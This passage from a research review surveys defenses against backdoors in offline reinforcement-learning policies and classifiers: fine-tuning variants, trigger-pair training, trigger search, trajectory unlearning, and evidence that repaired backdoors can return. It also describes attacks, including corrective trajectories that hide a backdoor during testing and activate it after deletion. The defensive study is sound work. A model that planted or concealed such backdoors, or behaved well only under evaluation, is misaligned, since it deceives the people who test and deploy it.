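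## Which changes to the fine-tuning make removal more likely?

The most direct way to strengthen fine-tuning is to add examples that pair the trigger with the correct action, as *TMT* did, but the user must know the trigger or find something close to it. Changing the optimizer doesn't require knowing the trigger. Several such changes work well on image classifiers, but almost nobody has tried them on policies.

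The linear policy used earlier to explain the mechanism is a quick way to check each idea. Its action is w·x + v·z, where z is 1 when the trigger is present and v is the backdoor. On clean data, only weight decay changes v.

| Change to the fine-tuning | Effect on v |
|---|---|
| Learning rate ten times higher | Weight decay works faster, leaving 22% of v after 50,000 steps instead of 86% |
| Resetting the weights | A small random value replaces v, and clean data leave it there |
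| Sharpness-aware training | None |
| Records that show the trigger with the correct action | Training shrinks v directly |

In a real network, clean and triggered states share weights, so all four changes can weaken a backdoor. Higher learning rates and sharpness-aware training depend on this sharing because they mostly amplify whatever effect the clean data already have.

### Higher learning rates

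*Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022) proposes super-fine-tuning, a schedule that moves the learning rate up and down during training. The large updates at high rates should make a classifier forget the trigger quickly, while the low rates preserve its accuracy on clean images.

*UNIDOOR* (2025) describes the super-fine-tuning schedule as more effective than plain fine-tuning in classifiers, but found that it worked badly on policies in two simple control tasks, Acrobot (swinging up a jointed chain) and Pendulum. Plain fine-tuning ran for 1 million steps on Acrobot and 5 million on Pendulum. It gradually lowered the attack success rate, though not to zero, and hardly affected ordinary performance. With super-fine-tuning, the attack success rate began to fall sooner but fell less overall, while ordinary performance dropped sharply and never recovered.

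These policies trained in the live environment, where a policy that gets worse also collects worse data to learn from. Offline fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, so the same schedule might do less harm there. It would still be risky, because in Riaño and colleagues' experiments with recorded data, the highest learning rate was the only one that repaired much of the damage, and it also ruined policies.

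### Resetting the last layer

The last layer of a policy network turns its internal features into an action. Resetting that layer to random weights breaks the learned link between the trigger's features and the bad action. Training on clean data then rebuilds only the links that clean data use. The harmful link stays broken if the trigger has features of its own, as in the linear policy, but training may rebuild it if the trigger shares features with clean states.

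Min and colleagues found both situations in classifiers, depending on the poisoning rate. At 10 percent, retraining only the last layer removed the backdoor. At 1 percent, resetting the last layer and then fine-tuning the whole network did not shift the tangled features of clean and triggered images enough to separate them. Their method, feature shift tuning, therefore also pushes the last layer away from its original weights throughout fine-tuning, which forces the earlier layers to change too.

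Plain fine-tuning removed backdoors from classifiers at a 10 percent poisoning rate, but BAFFLE's backdoors mostly survived it at the same rate, so they might survive a reset too.

With a critic-based algorithm, the user would also have to choose which network to reset. BCQ selects its final action using the critic's values, so resetting only the network that proposes actions would leave the bad action's inflated value in place. In a large robot model, if the parts that fine-tuning hardly changes lie in earlier layers, a reset might disconnect a backdoor like the one Zhou and colleagues planted without erasing it. No published experiment appears to have tried either a reset or feature shift tuning on an offline policy.

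### Sharpness-aware training

Plain fine-tuning changes a network's weights very little when the network already fits the clean data. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, confirmed this in a classifier and found that the weights of the neurons most involved in the backdoor changed no more than the others. Those neurons did tend to have unusually large weights, which the paper's method, FT-SAM, exploits.

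Each update has two steps. The first finds a small change ε to the weights that would increase the clean loss as much as possible, with a larger allowance for larger weights. The second calculates the gradient at the changed weights and applies it to the original ones:

> new weights = weights − learning rate × gradient of the clean loss at (weights + ε).

The disturbed network makes bigger errors on the same clean data, so the updates are bigger. This doesn't help in the linear policy, where v doesn't affect the clean loss and ε therefore doesn't change v.

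Zhu and colleagues tested ten attacks on a classifier for small images and used 5 percent of the clean data to repair it. The table gives the average results and those for three of the attacks.

| | Before | Plain fine-tuning | FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average of ten | 95.7% | 38.8% | 2.5% |
| Blend | 97.7% | 82.2% | 4.9% |
| LF | 99.1% | 93.9% | 3.8% |
| WaNet | 98.9% | 1.3% | 1.0% |
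| Accuracy on clean images, average | 91.2% | 91.8% | 92.1% |

Plain fine-tuning nearly removed four of the ten backdoors but left another four with success rates above 65 percent. FT-SAM reduced the success rates of all ten to below 5 percent without lowering average accuracy.

*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* (2023) argues that training on poisoned data tends to leave a network in a sharp minimum, where small changes to the weights raise the loss quickly. To remove the backdoor, its method moves the network to a flatter minimum by retraining a single layer with an optimizer that accounts for the curvature of the loss.

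Nobody seems to have tested either method on an offline policy. FT-SAM looks promising for BAFFLE's policies because their errors on clean data were probably small when fine-tuning began. It would be simplest to try with behavior cloning or a Decision Transformer, because each has a single loss. A critic's training target depends on its own estimates, so disturbing its weights could also make training unstable.

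### Showing the trigger with the correct action

A record that shows the trigger with the correct action a gives the linear policy the gradient it otherwise lacks:

> gradient on v = (w·x + v − a) · 1 ≈ v,

since w·x is already close to a. The gradient is as large as the backdoor itself and disappears only when the backdoor does. Suppose half of each batch consists of such records, the learning rate is 0.0003 and w stays the same. Plain gradient steps would then halve v in about 4,600 steps, compared with about 231,000 for weight decay alone.

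In a network, a triggered record is very similar to other triggered states, and its error is the full distance between the bad action and the correct one. A clean record usually has little similarity to triggered states and a small error.

The correction is less complete in critic-based methods. A record of the good action trains the critic's value for that action but doesn't directly lower the inflated value of the bad one. CQL would lower that value because it penalizes unrecorded actions in the states it trains on. With TD3+BC, the behavior-cloning term would pull the policy toward the good action, but the critic might still pull it toward the bad one.

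*TMT* shows how to create such records without a second, trustworthy policy. A frozen copy of the backdoored policy serves as the teacher, since its actions are still good when the trigger is absent. The teacher's normal actions run in two copies of the environment, one with the trigger and one without, which produces matched pairs of observations. A student policy starts from the same weights and minimizes

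> loss = (student's action without trigger − teacher's normal action)² + (student's action with trigger − teacher's normal action)².

Before the repair, the three attacks tested reduced task success with the trigger to between 0 and 0.4 percent. Afterward, success with the trigger was within about 1 percentage point of success without it. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, which used a different attack, the backdoor still worked more than 70 percent of the time after fine-tuning on clean data alone. *TMT* calls its results preliminary, and it tested the repair on the same triggers it had trained against.

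Fine-tuning against a simple trigger wouldn't require a second environment. A user who knew BAFFLE's trigger could set the three velocity readings in clean recordings to the trigger's values and keep the recorded actions. Fine-tuning on these edited recordings would be entirely offline, but no published study appears to have tried it.

### Finding an unknown trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method for users who don't know the trigger. It was studied in the two-player games from *BACKDOORL*, where the opponent's movements are the trigger. To search for the trigger, users freeze the suspect agent and train an opponent against it. The opponent moves for 10 steps (40 in the ant race) and then stands still for 50. The opponent earns a large reward if the suspect agent falls over or, in the ant race, collects abnormally little reward. The movements that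 earn this large reward are the suspected trigger.

A single search often fails to find a trigger. In the ant race, as few as 11.6 percent of searches found one, so Guo and colleagues ran many with different random starting conditions. Together, the searches identified every backdoored agent and flagged no clean ones.

One repair method takes episodes in which the suspected trigger made the agent fail and looks at each step for an action that leads to more reward. It then trains the agent by behavior cloning on a mixture of these corrected episodes and normal ones. With the same number of training samples, agents repaired this way had a winning rate at least 3 percent higher than those repaired with BACKDOORL's plain fine-tuning in all four games.

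That minimum margin is small, but training against an imperfect copy of the trigger still improved the agent's results against the real one, even though the recovered movements didn't always match the attacker's. Adding more corrected examples didn't always help. In the ant race, results got worse beyond about 1,000.

Finding the trigger and correcting the actions both require live play, so only the final behavior cloning is offline. An offline user could look for small changes to recorded observations that greatly change the policy's action, but this would probably turn up ordinary weaknesses as well as the backdoor. A successor, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026), also searches for the trigger through live runs, then plans around it at deployment instead of retraining the policy.

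### Forgetting identified trajectories

A user who has the original dataset and knows which trajectories are poisoned could try to make the policy forget them. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author also led BAFFLE, does this for offline policies in two stages.

The first stage runs for 8,000 steps. It trains the policy to take actions with a low estimated value in states from the unwanted trajectories and a high one in states from the rest:

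> maximize (average Q in remaining states) − λ · (average Q in unwanted states),

where λ sets the strength of the forgetting. This can make the policy unstable, so a second stage of 2,000 steps trains on the remaining data alone and pulls the critic's values there back toward those of the original critic. The whole procedure took about three and a half minutes, compared with more than three hours for retraining.

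Gong and colleagues used an audit of the critic's values to estimate how many unwanted trajectories still influenced the policy.

| | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch | 2.7% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Plain fine-tuning on the remaining data | 73.8% | 44.2% | 60.1% |
| TrajDeleter | 7.4% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

Plain fine-tuning for the same 10,000 steps left much of the influence in place, which is consistent with how poorly it removed BAFFLE's backdoors. The comparison makes TrajDeleter look somewhat better than it is, because the audit measures values that TrajDeleter is designed to change.

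Gong and colleagues also tested TrajDeleter on poisoned data, but the poison had no trigger. They replaced actions in some trajectories with 1.5 times the average action, which lowered returns by 37.0 percent on Hopper, 7.0 percent on Half-Cheetah and 18.8 percent on Walker2d. After TrajDeleter removed those trajectories, average returns were within 2 percent of those of policies retrained on clean data. This is encouraging for ordinary poisoning, but it doesn't show that TrajDeleter can remove a backdoor.

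TrajDeleter may not remove a backdoor, because it defines forgetting as performing worse in the states of the unwanted trajectories. In a backdoor attack, those are the triggered states, where a policy-level attacker wants the policy to perform badly. The policy might just replace the attacker's action with another bad one. The first stage also keeps training the critic on the full dataset, including the false rewards. The method could still work, since moving away from an action with an inflated value might lead back to the normal one, but only measuring returns with the trigger present would show this.

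Someone who can identify the poisoned records also has better options. They can remove those records and retrain the policy, which takes only three hours for policies this small and ensures that the backdoor is gone. If the dataset is too large for that, they can find the trigger in the poisoned records and add it to clean records that show the correct action.

### How well do corrective trajectories work in offline reinforcement learning?

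Wang and colleagues provide the only substantial evidence from offline policies. In their attack, the corrective trajectories described earlier keep the backdoor inactive while the data holder tests the policy. The attacker then asks the data holder to delete those trajectories, for example under a privacy law, and the backdoor becomes active.

When the data included the corrective trajectories, a trigger lasting up to 10 steps lowered the return by an average of 10.1 percent across six combinations of robot and algorithm. After retraining without those trajectories, the average drop was 33.5 percent.

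Changes in the clean return also affect these percentages, so the absolute damage is a better guide. It averaged 336 points of return with the corrective trajectories, 966 after deleting them, and 200 after deleting ordinary clean trajectories instead, as a control.

The corrective trajectories suppressed some trigger schedules much better than others. The averages below cover the same six policies.

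| Trigger schedule | Average drop with corrective trajectories | Average drop after their deletion |
|---|---|---|
| One burst of 5 steps | 2.2% | 23.1% |
| One burst of 10 steps | 10.1% | 33.5% |
| One burst of 20 steps | 21.4% | 40.6% |
| Every 10th step | 18.1% | 75.9% |
| Every 20th step | 7.6% | 40.9% |
| Every 50th step | 17.9% | 40.2% |

For TD3+BC on Walker2d, the 10-step burst lowered the return by only 4.0 percent, but showing the trigger at every tenth step lowered it by 52.3 percent, even with the corrective trajectories present. Testing only the short burst would have made this backdoor look almost harmless. The control is less clear for the repeated triggers, because deleting ordinary clean trajectories also caused sizable drops when the trigger appeared every 10 or 20 steps.

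The benefit looks smaller when compared with Wang and colleagues' replication of BAFFLE, which used 10 percent poisoned data and no corrective trajectories. The average drop there was 16.0 percent, only about 6 points more than with corrective trajectories. The policies retrained after deletion had an average drop twice as large as the BAFFLE policies, even though only 2.5 to 5 percent of their data was poisoned. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues chose the mix of trajectories separately for each combination, which may have favored mixes with a large effect.

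Fine-tuning on corrective examples might work better than these figures suggest, because Wang and colleagues' policies were trained on corrective and poisoned trajectories at the same time. A user who fine-tunes a downloaded policy would have no poisoned trajectories in the fine-tuning data.

### Can a suppressed backdoor return?

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the suppression lasted only while the corrective trajectories stayed in the data. Retraining from scratch on the remaining poisoned data would be expected to bring the backdoor back. More worryingly, the backdoor came back without a complete retraining in three combinations where they instead used TrajDeleter to remove the influence of the corrective trajectories from the finished policy. The performance drop rose by 14.4, 20.7 and 35.7 percentage points. But TrajDeleter actively worked against the corrective trajectories while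 the poisoned ones stayed in the data, so this was a much harsher test than further training on clean recordings.

Deletion can activate backdoors in classifiers too. In *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025), the trigger appears both in images of the attacker's chosen class and in correctly labeled images of other classes. Making the model forget the second group more than doubled attack success in some cases. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes a similar attack in which even the poisoned images have correct labels.

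Repaired classifiers can also keep traces of a backdoor that an attacker can exploit. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) found that existing repair methods left many of the backdoor's features in the network. Adjusting the triggered inputs without changing the weights raised attack success on repaired models by 66.13 percent on average. A low attack success rate with the original trigger may therefore be weak evidence that a slightly different trigger will fail.

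*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tested how easily new poisoned data could bring back a backdoor. After two pruning-based repairs, as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate in a model that describes images. The paper's own repair, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor uses, made the backdoor return much more slowly. The comparison did not include a model that had never been poisoned, so some of the effect of the 50 samples could come from creating a new backdoor.

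None of these experiments shows a repaired backdoor returning after training on clean data alone. The closest evidence is the watermark work described earlier, in which some faded watermarks recovered when classifiers were trained again on their original data. For offline policies, nobody appears to have repaired a backdoor with corrective examples and then continued training without them. Until someone does, it makes sense to keep those examples in every later round of fine-tuning and to leave out the original dataset, which may be poisoned.
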